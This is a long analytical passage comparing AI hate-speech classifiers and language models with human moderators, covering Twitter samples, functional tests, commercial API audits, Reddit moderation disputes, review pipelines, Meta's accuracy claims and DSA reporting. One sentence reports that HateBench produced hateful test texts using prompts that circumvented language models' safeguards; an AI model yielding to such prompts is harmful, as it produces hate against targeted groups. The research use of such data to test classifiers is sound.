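The annotators' votes are closer to a human score. The study reports these votes for 423 of the hateful tweets. All three annotators had called 103 of them hateful, two had called 151 hateful, and only one had called the other 169 hateful. The average annotator therefore recognised 61% of these tweets, and a majority vote would have caught 60%. The true figures may be lower, since nobody reviewed tweets that all three annotators had considered harmless. But the first author decided the final label, so some of the missed votes on the 169 tweets may reflect differences of opinion rather than oversights. The study doesn't report how often individual annotators wrongly called a tweet hateful, so we can't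 calculate their precision or compare them fully with a classifier.

### Classifiers on the same tweets

The researchers tested Perspective API and widely used open-source classifiers in each language. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate, which is 0.003 here. Perspective did best in all eight languages, scoring from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French. Its English score of 0.11 is almost 60 times what a random ranking would get, but no threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall.

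GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, achieved high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may be part of the reason. It described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators' rule required a direct attack or incitement. It also listed age, disability and caste, which the annotators' definition did not. Some of the model's false alarms may therefore have been correct under its instructions. OpenAI has since released a newer model, which might do much better with the annotators' own rules.

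Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful. These tweets were the largest source of the classifiers' false alarms. For example, "Only an idiot would write an article this bad" has the tone of hate speech but doesn't target a protected group. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted or reported someone else's hate.

The scores were much more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of tweets by score. About 1 in 22 tweets in that group was hateful, compared with 1 in 345 in a random sample.

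### The earlier sample, HateDay

Many of the same researchers had already published *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a smaller sample from the same day. It contains 240,000 random tweets labeled by annotators, 20,000 for each of the same languages and countries. The researchers tested classifiers on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, the short test sentences mentioned in the previous section. Average precision was 0.872 on HateCheck, 0.40 on the academic datasets and 0.094 on the random tweets.

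Part of this drop occurs because hate is rarer among ordinary tweets, which lowers average precision even if the classifier is just as good at telling hateful tweets from the rest. The three figures therefore exaggerate how much worse the classifiers did on ordinary tweets. They still did badly, since even the best classifier for each language or country never had precision and recall both above 50% at the same threshold.

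Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the classifiers made errors because the kinds of hate in their training data differed from those on Twitter. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries, and the classifiers often missed it. They did better where the targets in the datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples), while the amount of training data made no clear difference. If this is right, adding a few thousand labeled examples of hate against neglected targets would help more than adding another 100,000 for the usual ones.

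HateDay's annotators called 0.7% of tweets hateful, more than twice the later study's share. HateDay counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in German. The later study followed Twitter's policy, which did not protect political groups. The base rate therefore depends on the definition of hate as well as the platform. For the classifier in the first table, a base rate of 0.7% instead of 0.29% would raise precision from 10% to 22%.

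### Tests that locate the failures

A random sample shows how often a classifier fails, but it contains too few hateful posts to show which kinds the classifier gets wrong. HateDay's random sample for Kenya had only 31. HateCheck is instead a functional test, made up of groups of sentences written to test one ability each, such as recognising negation or a reclaimed slur (one that members of the targeted group use for themselves). To take an invented example, a classifier that flags both "Immigrants are vermin" and "Nobody should call immigrants vermin" has probably learned to react to the words and not to who is attacking whom. On HateCheck, Perspective made fewer such errors than the open-source models but had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate).

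*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services for similar failures, using texts from four datasets with equal numbers of hateful or toxic texts and harmless ones. The table shows two of them. Civil Comments consists of fairly long news comments with explicit abuse, and the audit used only those on which all annotators agreed. SBIC contains more implicit hate, such as stereotypes.

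| | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

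All five services missed a larger share of the hate in SBIC. On a third dataset, ToxiGen, which contains machine-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the texts it missed.

On the balanced Civil Comments test, Amazon is more accurate than Perspective, at 92.2% compared with 87.8%. But on a platform where 500 of every 100,000 comments are toxic, the same error rates would mean about 7,500 mistakes per 100,000 comments for Amazon and about 3,400 for Perspective. A company running such a platform that chose by accuracy on the balanced test would pick the service that makes more than twice as many mistakes.

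The services also relied heavily on words that name a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless. A single accuracy figure can hide this type of error, which a human reader would be unlikely to make.

The audit dates from 2024, and the providers may have changed their services since. Research has also been slow to test for these failures. In a review of 56 studies by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy, only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*

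Hateful text written by language models is a newer problem for classifiers. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 groups from six language models, often using prompts that circumvented the models' safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the texts. The best of eight classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.864, but scores varied with which model wrote the text. Perspective scored 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.621 on GPT-4's.

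Swearing seems to explain much of the drop. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly cleared only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 82% of GPT-3.5's. The same confusion of rude text with hateful text lowered precision on Twitter.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the experiment in September and got similar results. It also tested the classifiers on human-written comments from Measuring Hate Speech, and most scored at least 0.1 lower on these than on machine-written text, so machine-written hate is not always harder to detect. Many of the machine-written texts came from simple prompts, and a model that openly insults a group on request may produce more obvious examples than people do. OpenAI's moderation service did especially well on an extended dataset, but an OpenAI model had helped to judge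 those texts, so the two may make the same mistakes.

### Moderators who overrule each other

The reference labels discussed so far came from annotators. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) instead used working moderators' decisions: 4.3 million approvals and removals over five years from 24 Reddit communities that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. Many of these communities discuss politics or controversial topics. A comment or post counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions about it.

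Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, but a disputed case has at least two actions by definition, so at most 8% of the about 3.7 million comments in the logs can have been disputed.

According to the paper, 87% of disputes started with an automated decision and ended with a human one, usually because a person reversed a bot's removal. The exact share is doubtful, because the paper also attributes 54% of disputed actions to cases without a bot. Both figures can be right only if the cases without a bot averaged more than 25 actions each. In one example, a filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to catch discussion of transgender topics. These bots were mostly keyword filters, so their mistakes are weak evidence about language models.

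Moderators who overruled a colleague had, on average, 51 days more experience than that colleague. This fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's experienced moderators outscored lightly trained ones, though seniority may also decide whose opinion prevails.

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment, a description of the community and its rules, and had to predict the final decision. The best, Llama 70B, had these scores:

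| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only human moderators | 0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.59 |
| Disputed, only human moderators | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.51 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model was hardly better than chance on the cases that divided people and not much better on the easy ones. GPT-5 Mini and a Gemini Flash model, also tested, did no better overall.

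Almost 40% of the comments entered the log when moderators removed or restored a whole thread at once, a decision nobody could predict from the comment alone. The low scores therefore do not mean that the model misread four comments in ten. The study also had no human baseline, which could have come from moderators of the same communities working with the same limited information. Most cases were not about hate speech, which made up only about 9% of disputed cases with a stated reason.

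### The rest of a moderator's job

The Reddit test is closer to real moderation than most because the models received each community's rules. Like both Twitter studies, it left out the surrounding conversation, although 57% of the tweets in the later Twitter study's language samples were replies. In *HateDay*, several high-scoring tweets labeled "neutral" were replies that might have been hateful in context.

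"Lock up your bikes, a foreign family has moved in", one of the invented texts from the first section, is hateful on its own. But the writer may be a mother repeating what a neighbour said about her family, and the next comment may be a friend's offer of help. In that case, a moderator who opens the thread will leave the post up, because removing it would silence the person under attack. That decision would be marked wrong in a labelling test.

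Moderators also have to keep up with changes in policy and language. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) points out that new code words appear, old words change meaning and people alter spellings to avoid detection. A test with fixed texts and labels can't measure how quickly a moderator or a classifier adapts. Communities also differ in what they accept. On Reddit, these differences moved a model's typical rate of agreement with moderators on disputed cases from 46% to 60%.

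A moderator who decides that a post breaks a rule may also have to choose a sanction. Platforms can delete the post, add a warning, restrict it by age or country, hold it temporarily or stop recommending it. If two moderators both call a post hateful, F1 scores their decisions the same, even if one deletes the post and the other stops recommending it.

If the writer appeals, someone has to reconsider the case, perhaps with new information, such as an explanation that the post quotes a song. The reviewer must be able to recognise their own or a colleague's mistake. The Reddit reversals are the nearest thing to a test of this ability, but they came from moderators checking each other's work, not from formal appeals.

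A prompted model could take on parts of this job if a developer adds the thread and the new policy to the prompt, or asks for a sanction and a reason. But a high score on isolated texts is no evidence that the model does these things well.

### Speed, coverage and consistency

A classifier can be useful even if people are more accurate on every post, because people can't read every post. About 50 million English tweets appeared on the day of the Twitter studies. At 100 tweets an hour and eight hours a day, it would take more than 60,000 moderators to read them all. A team of 1,000 could read 1.6% of them. If they picked tweets at random and never made a mistake, they would find only 1.6% of the hate. If a classifier picked the tweets, moderators could review 1% of them and find 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries in *HateDay*.

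Speed matters because a post does most of its harm when people see it. Removing a post after five months protects few readers, even if the decision is correct. A classifier can score a post before anyone has read it, so a platform can also warn the writer first, as the comment software Talk does.

The argument from consistency is that similar posts should get the same treatment. Weber and colleagues found that their fine-tuned BERT classifier always gave the same answer for the same text on the same hardware. Human annotators in the toxicity data described earlier, however, contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments on which others had split six to four.

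But a classifier can also be consistently wrong. If it treats a dialect as abusive, it does so for everyone who writes in it, whereas the mistakes of a hundred moderators would vary. Treating identical texts identically also does not guarantee that people are treated equally. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that language models sometimes changed their classification when the text signalled the speaker's ethnicity, though larger models did so less.

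Different systems also disagree with each other. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven of them on the same content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they counted as hateful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, treated slurs as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. These models are old by now, but the problem is not limited to them. A company that replaces its classifier may change how its policy is applied, even if the written policy stays the same.

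### AI ranking and human review

The most common way to combine the two is to have a classifier select posts and a person judge them. This improves the person's results as well as the classifier's. The moderator from the start of this section, who recognises 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, would have a precision of about 21% on random tweets at a base rate of 0.29%. In the top 3.2% of the classifier's ranking, about 4.5% of tweets are hateful, and the same error rates give a precision of 81%. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmless tweets in that part of the ranking are the rude and ambiguous ones that people also find difficult. The moderator would also never see the half of the hateful tweets that rank lower.

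*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulates such a system in four steps:

1. The best classifier for the language gives each tweet a hate score.
2. The simulation multiplies the score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the tweet's engagement in its first ten minutes. Popular tweets move up, but a few viral ones can't crowd out everything else.
3. Moderators review tweets from the top. Each reviews 100 an hour for eight hours, and three people review every tweet, so 1,000 moderators get through about 267,000 tweets a day.
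4. The result is the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that belongs to the tweets they reviewed.

If the moderators Twitter reported having in 2023 spent 31% of their time on hate speech, the system would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages. Preventing 80% in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators working at once and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, it would take 7,200 moderators and cost 2.6%. For English alone, using three reviewers would cost 1.3% of revenue, far below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act.

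Ranking by engagement makes the task affordable because most hateful tweets get little or no attention. Two-thirds of them had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost about twice as much.

The simulation is optimistic partly because it assumes that reviewers act on every hateful tweet they read. A majority of the study's annotators recognised only 60% of the hateful tweets for which it reports their votes. If reviewers did no better, and missed popular tweets as often as others, the 80% would fall to 48%. Reviewers might be more alert than the annotators, who had to read thousands of mostly harmless tweets, but they might also trust the classifier's score too much. The simulation can't test either possibility, because no moderators worked with the ranking.

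The simulation also ranks tweets by their early engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented, even though it happens before anyone can review the tweet. The result is realistic only if later engagement goes to roughly the same tweets.

Another arrangement lets the AI decide easy cases and passes uncertain ones to people. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for this. The method uses past human decisions to learn where the AI tends to be wrong, then corrects the AI's answer and confidence. It accepts the answer only if the confidence is above a threshold, which is set to keep the error rate below a limit the user chooses. Otherwise a person decides, and the method learns from that decision too. On four datasets, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than other methods. As far as the paper's summary indicates, none of the datasets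 was specifically about hate speech.

 

The guarantee assumes that the human answer is always correct, which is hard to ensure in moderation. When moderators disagree about a post, the method can only learn to predict the answer of the reviewer who happened to get it. It would reproduce that reviewer's blind spots and count the result as safe.

Both arrangements also miss hateful posts that the classifier gives a low score, such as coded insults. These posts never enter the queue, so moderators can't correct the mistakes and the classifier can't be retrained on the corrections. A platform can find such posts by adding a small random sample of unflagged posts to the moderators' work. At a base rate of 0.29%, moderators would have to read roughly 350 of these to find one hateful post, and more if the classifier has already caught most of the hate.

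## What platforms say about AI and human reviewers

Social media companies could run the best tests of AI against human moderators, because they have the posts in context, the full policy and the moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported such comparisons since 2025 and says its AI does better. Its announcements include few details of the tests and no separate result for hate speech.

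### Meta's claims since 2025

| Announced | Content | AI compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Select policy areas", not named | Human performance | AI beginning to do better; no figures |
| December 2025 | Celebrity impersonation | Existing automation and human review | AI did better; no figures |
| March 2026 | Adult sexual solicitation | Review teams | Twice as much found, over 60% fewer mistakes |
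| November 2026 | Violations in general, on average | Humans | 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations found |

In May 2025, Meta claimed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that language models did better than people in some areas. Meta had trained the models on its Community Standards, the rules for what people may post, and tested whether they could recognise violations. The report doesn't name the areas, so readers can't tell whether hate speech was one of them.

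In the impersonation test in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the models outperformed Meta's "current automation and human review systems", so the result doesn't show how a reviewer would have done alone. Impersonation is also a different kind of task, because there is a factual answer to whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names, but often not to whether a joke about immigrants is hateful.

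In March 2026, Meta gave its first figures, reporting that its AI found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams. Meta does not say whether both judged the same posts, so the AI may have judged better or simply looked at more posts. Suppose that people check 10,000 reported posts containing 1,000 violations and find 900 of them, while an AI scans 100,000 posts containing 4,000 violations and finds 2,000. The AI finds more than twice as many violations, even though it recognises only 50% of those it reads and people recognise 90%.

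According to the same announcement, AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. That is a good reason to use the AI, but reviewers may never have seen those attempts, so it is not evidence that they would have misjudged them.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

The November 2026 figures come from Meta's reply to a Guardian article. According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta attributed them to its "latest tests". But the same two numbers were already public in June. They appear in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 also summarised that article on June 25, in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Unless new tests happened to give identical results, the figures were at least five months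 old.

Meta may have changed models in the meantime. heise online reports that the company had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta didn't specify in its statement which of the two made 13% fewer mistakes.

Interpreting a relative figure like this also requires a starting rate. If people make 10 mistakes per 100 decisions, 13% fewer is 8.7, and the AI would avoid 13,000 mistakes over a million decisions. If people make 1 mistake per 100, 13% fewer is 0.87, and the AI would avoid 1,300. A lower starting rate also requires a larger test. For the difference to exceed the 95% margin of error, the AI and the human reviewers would each have to make about 3,900 decisions at the higher rate and about 42,000 at the lower one, or fewer if both judged the same posts.

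It is also unclear what Meta counted as a mistake. In its enforcement reports, Meta usually uses the word for the removal of a post that broke no rule, and it probably does here too. But the word could also cover violating posts that a reviewer leaves up. Suppose a sample contains 1,200 violating posts. People find 900 of them and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts, while the AI finds 10% more violations than people do.

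| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 300 | 100 |
| AI, if 13% applies to harmless posts removed | 990 | 210 | 87 |
| AI, if 13% applies to all mistakes together | 990 | 210 | 138 |

In the last row, the AI makes 348 mistakes, 13% fewer than the human reviewers' 400, but it removes 38% more harmless posts. It would therefore be a better choice than human reviewers for someone who worries mainly about missed violations, but not for someone who worries mainly about free expression.

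An AI can also make fewer mistakes overall while making more on hate speech. If human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 10 of them on hate speech, an AI that makes 13 on hate speech and 74 on everything else still makes 13% fewer in total. Nothing in Meta's statement suggests that this happened, but ruling it out would require separate figures for each policy area.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

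According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares an AI system's answers with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before the system makes real decisions. If these reviewers also supplied the reference labels for the published figures, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the AI agreed with them more often than other reviewers did. The other reviewers may have been contractors from vendors such as Accenture.

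Experienced reviewers are reasonable judges of whether a decision follows Meta's policy. But a test scored against their answers can't show that AI is better than they are, because every disagreement counts as an error by the AI. The result can also depend on which moderators take part. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, well-trained moderators still beat GPT-4.

The AI may also have an advantage in matching the reference reviewers' labels. According to heise online, Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the people who decide appeals also label the test posts, the models have the same advantage as a classifier fine-tuned on labels from the people who labeled its test set.

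Even senior reviewers can miss coded hate. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The video includes the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because the word sounds like "juice". The emoji's meaning is fairly obvious in the video, but it might not be in a comment containing only the emoji. If the AI, the contractor and the senior reviewer all consider such a comment harmless, the test scores all three as correct.

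Meta's announcements omit the number of posts, the share of them that broke a rule (which strongly affects precision), and how much time and context the reviewers had. They say the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but an AI can answer in a language without being accurate in it. The March announcement says the systems adapt to slang, code words and the changing meanings of emoji, but gives no error rates for these.

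### The employees' account

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much more negative account in an article published on November 25, 2026. According to Dupré's summary, they said the AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and takes down posts that break no rule. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Employees also said users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected, even if they know someone at the company.

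Meta denied that its enforcement depends on political affiliation or advocacy, cited the 13% and 10% figures, and noted that users can appeal. According to The Decoder, an insider quoted in the Financial Times had made a similar complaint in June, saying that the models were removing or hiding harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise online reports that critics inside Meta consider its performance metrics insufficient, which Meta disputes.

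Both accounts can be true. In December 2024, before the current systems, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals might be mistakes. At 2 million removals a day, even a mistake rate of 8.7% would mean 174,000 wrong removals. Employees who handle complaints would constantly see absurd decisions, whether or not people would have made more of them. These employees know about failures that don't show up in an average, but their examples are not a random sample, so we can't use them to judge whether AI or human reviewers make fewer mistakes.

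The cuts could also affect the comparison. If a smaller team has to read more posts an hour, its reviewers will probably make more mistakes, and the AI will look better without having improved. Meta could rule this out by reporting how long reviewers had to make each decision and whether that changed between tests.

The Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of human review requests and that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% or more for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's summary of the report dates the move of the first half to 2025, while the Chinese summary dates it to 2026. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive, but the savings would give it a reason to replace reviewers even if the AI were only as good as they are.

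### Precision and prevalence

Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures combine AI and human decisions across all types of violation, so they can't show whether AI or human reviewers are more accurate, or how accurate either is on hate speech.

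The precision figures provide a rough check on the employees' account. If precision stayed level or rose while AI took over much of the review work, AI probably did not make removals much less accurate overall. An improvement of the size Meta reports would also be hard to see in these figures. If 9% of removals were wrong and AI cut those errors by 13%, precision would rise from 91% to 92.2%.

A company can raise precision by removing only the clearest violations. In 2025, Meta turned off some automated systems, required more confidence before a removal and relied more on user reports for less severe violations. Meta said that this halved its enforcement mistakes in the US within a quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a total reduction of more than 75%. Social Media Today objects that removing far less content leads to fewer mistakes anyway, and notes that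 Meta's proactive enforcement against hateful conduct had dropped significantly. If a platform cuts its removals from a million to 500,000 and 15% are still wrong, its mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000 even though its error rate hasn't changed.

Meta's best reply is that prevalence, its estimate of how much violating content people see, stayed about the same for most types of violation. But that estimate depends on who labels the sample of content it is based on. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both platforms, largely because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

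AI now also helps with this measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the next reports would reflect its use. Measured prevalence will be too low if the AI that measures it misses the same hateful posts as the AI that removes posts. Suppose 100 hateful posts appear, 20 of them in coded language that neither system recognises. If the moderation system removes 60 of the other 80, 40 hateful posts remain, but the measurement finds only 20.

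According to the next report, language models reduced the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Part of that drop could come from the new way of measuring prevalence, though the report may well be right. Having people label a random part of the same sample, without seeing the AI's labels, would separate the two effects.

Software can also fail in ways that testing before launch doesn't reveal. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms. Human reviewers make many mistakes, but they are unlikely to all start making the same new mistake at once.

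### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that use automated moderation to report indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram, must also break these indicators down by official EU language and describe their moderators' qualifications, training and support. This information would fill some of the gaps in Meta's announcements.

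The law does not, however, require platforms to publish an equivalent error rate for human decisions. An automated error rate of 5% may be better or worse than people would have achieved on the same posts. A platform can publish a human rate voluntarily, but the two rates are comparable only if both use the same definition of an error. A platform that counts only successful appeals as errors will report a lower rate than one that has experts re-read a random sample of its decisions.

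Even error rates calculated in the same way can be misleading, because platforms don't divide posts between AI and reviewers at random. Meta, for example, uses language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it is highly confident that the posts don't break its rules. If reviewers get 2% of 600 easy posts wrong and 15% of 400 difficult ones, they make 72 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, or 7.2%. If an AI then takes over 500 of the easy posts and also gets 2% of them wrong, the reviewers make 62 mistakes in the remaining 500 decisions, or 12.4%. The AI's error rate is now about a sixth of the reviewers', although both do equally well on easy posts and nobody has tested the AI on difficult ones.

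To avoid this, a platform could send a random share of posts to both the AI and a reviewer, and have other people judge the cases blind. It could then report the results for hate speech in each language. DSA error rates are still useful without such an experiment. For instance, they can show that one platform's automation does much worse in Bulgarian than in English, if the platform measures errors the same way in both languages.

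### Appeals and reversals

The DSA also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how often they reverse those decisions. If a platform restores 50 of 1,000 removed posts after appeals, at least 5% of its removals were wrong, assuming the restorations were right. The true share is probably higher, because many people don't appeal. In each row of the invented figures below, a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly.

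| | Appeals | Posts restored | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the wrongly removed users and a tenth of the others appeal; people decide | 140 | 50 | 36% |
| The appeal form is harder to find, so half as many appeal | 70 | 25 | 36% |
| As many appeal as in the first row, but the AI that removed the posts decides and repeats most of its mistakes | 140 | 10 | 7% |

The removals are equally accurate in all three rows. A drop in restored posts can therefore mean that a platform makes fewer mistakes, but it can also mean that the platform removes less, that users have given up on appealing, or that the appeal process has become worse. In early 2025, Meta reported fewer removals, appeals and restorations. If employees are right that users now struggle to get decisions corrected, a low number of restored posts in 2026 would be even harder to interpret.

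The outcome in the third row is less likely if people decide the appeals. According to the Chinese summary of the Financial Times article, human reviewers usually handle appeals at Meta, and Meta says people will continue to make the final decision when users appeal the loss of an account. The EU's DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from relying on automation alone.

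Appeals reveal little about the hate speech that a platform misses. People whose hateful posts stay up have no reason to appeal, and those who report such a post may not pursue it after the platform rejects their report. A system may also restore few posts simply because it removes few. Successful appeals are more useful for finding what the AI repeatedly misclassifies, such as a dialect or a reclaimed slur.

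### Calls for outside checks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published two articles on automated moderation in July 2026. It accepts that AI could spare moderators some disturbing work and might become more accurate than current methods, but says that "the jury is still out" on accuracy. In the second article, EFF recommends that automation help human moderators rather than replace them, that companies regularly audit it for bias, and that people decide appeals.

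EFF supports its case partly with failures of older systems. According to leaked Meta documents it cites, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deleted posts were harmless, not that Meta deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. The figure shows how badly a system can fail in one language, but it is weak evidence of how accurate Meta's current language models are. The case for human appeals depends less on such figures, because users may need to explain a post's context even if the AI is usually right.

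The Oversight Board is more optimistic about Meta's plans. In March 2026, its co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. But they warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight.

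The Oversight Board has since had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. On October 1, 2026, the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a study of AI moderation and asked the public for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers. The Board can examine parts of Meta's system that other researchers can't, but those researchers will be able to check Meta's figures only if Meta or the Board publishes the data behind them.
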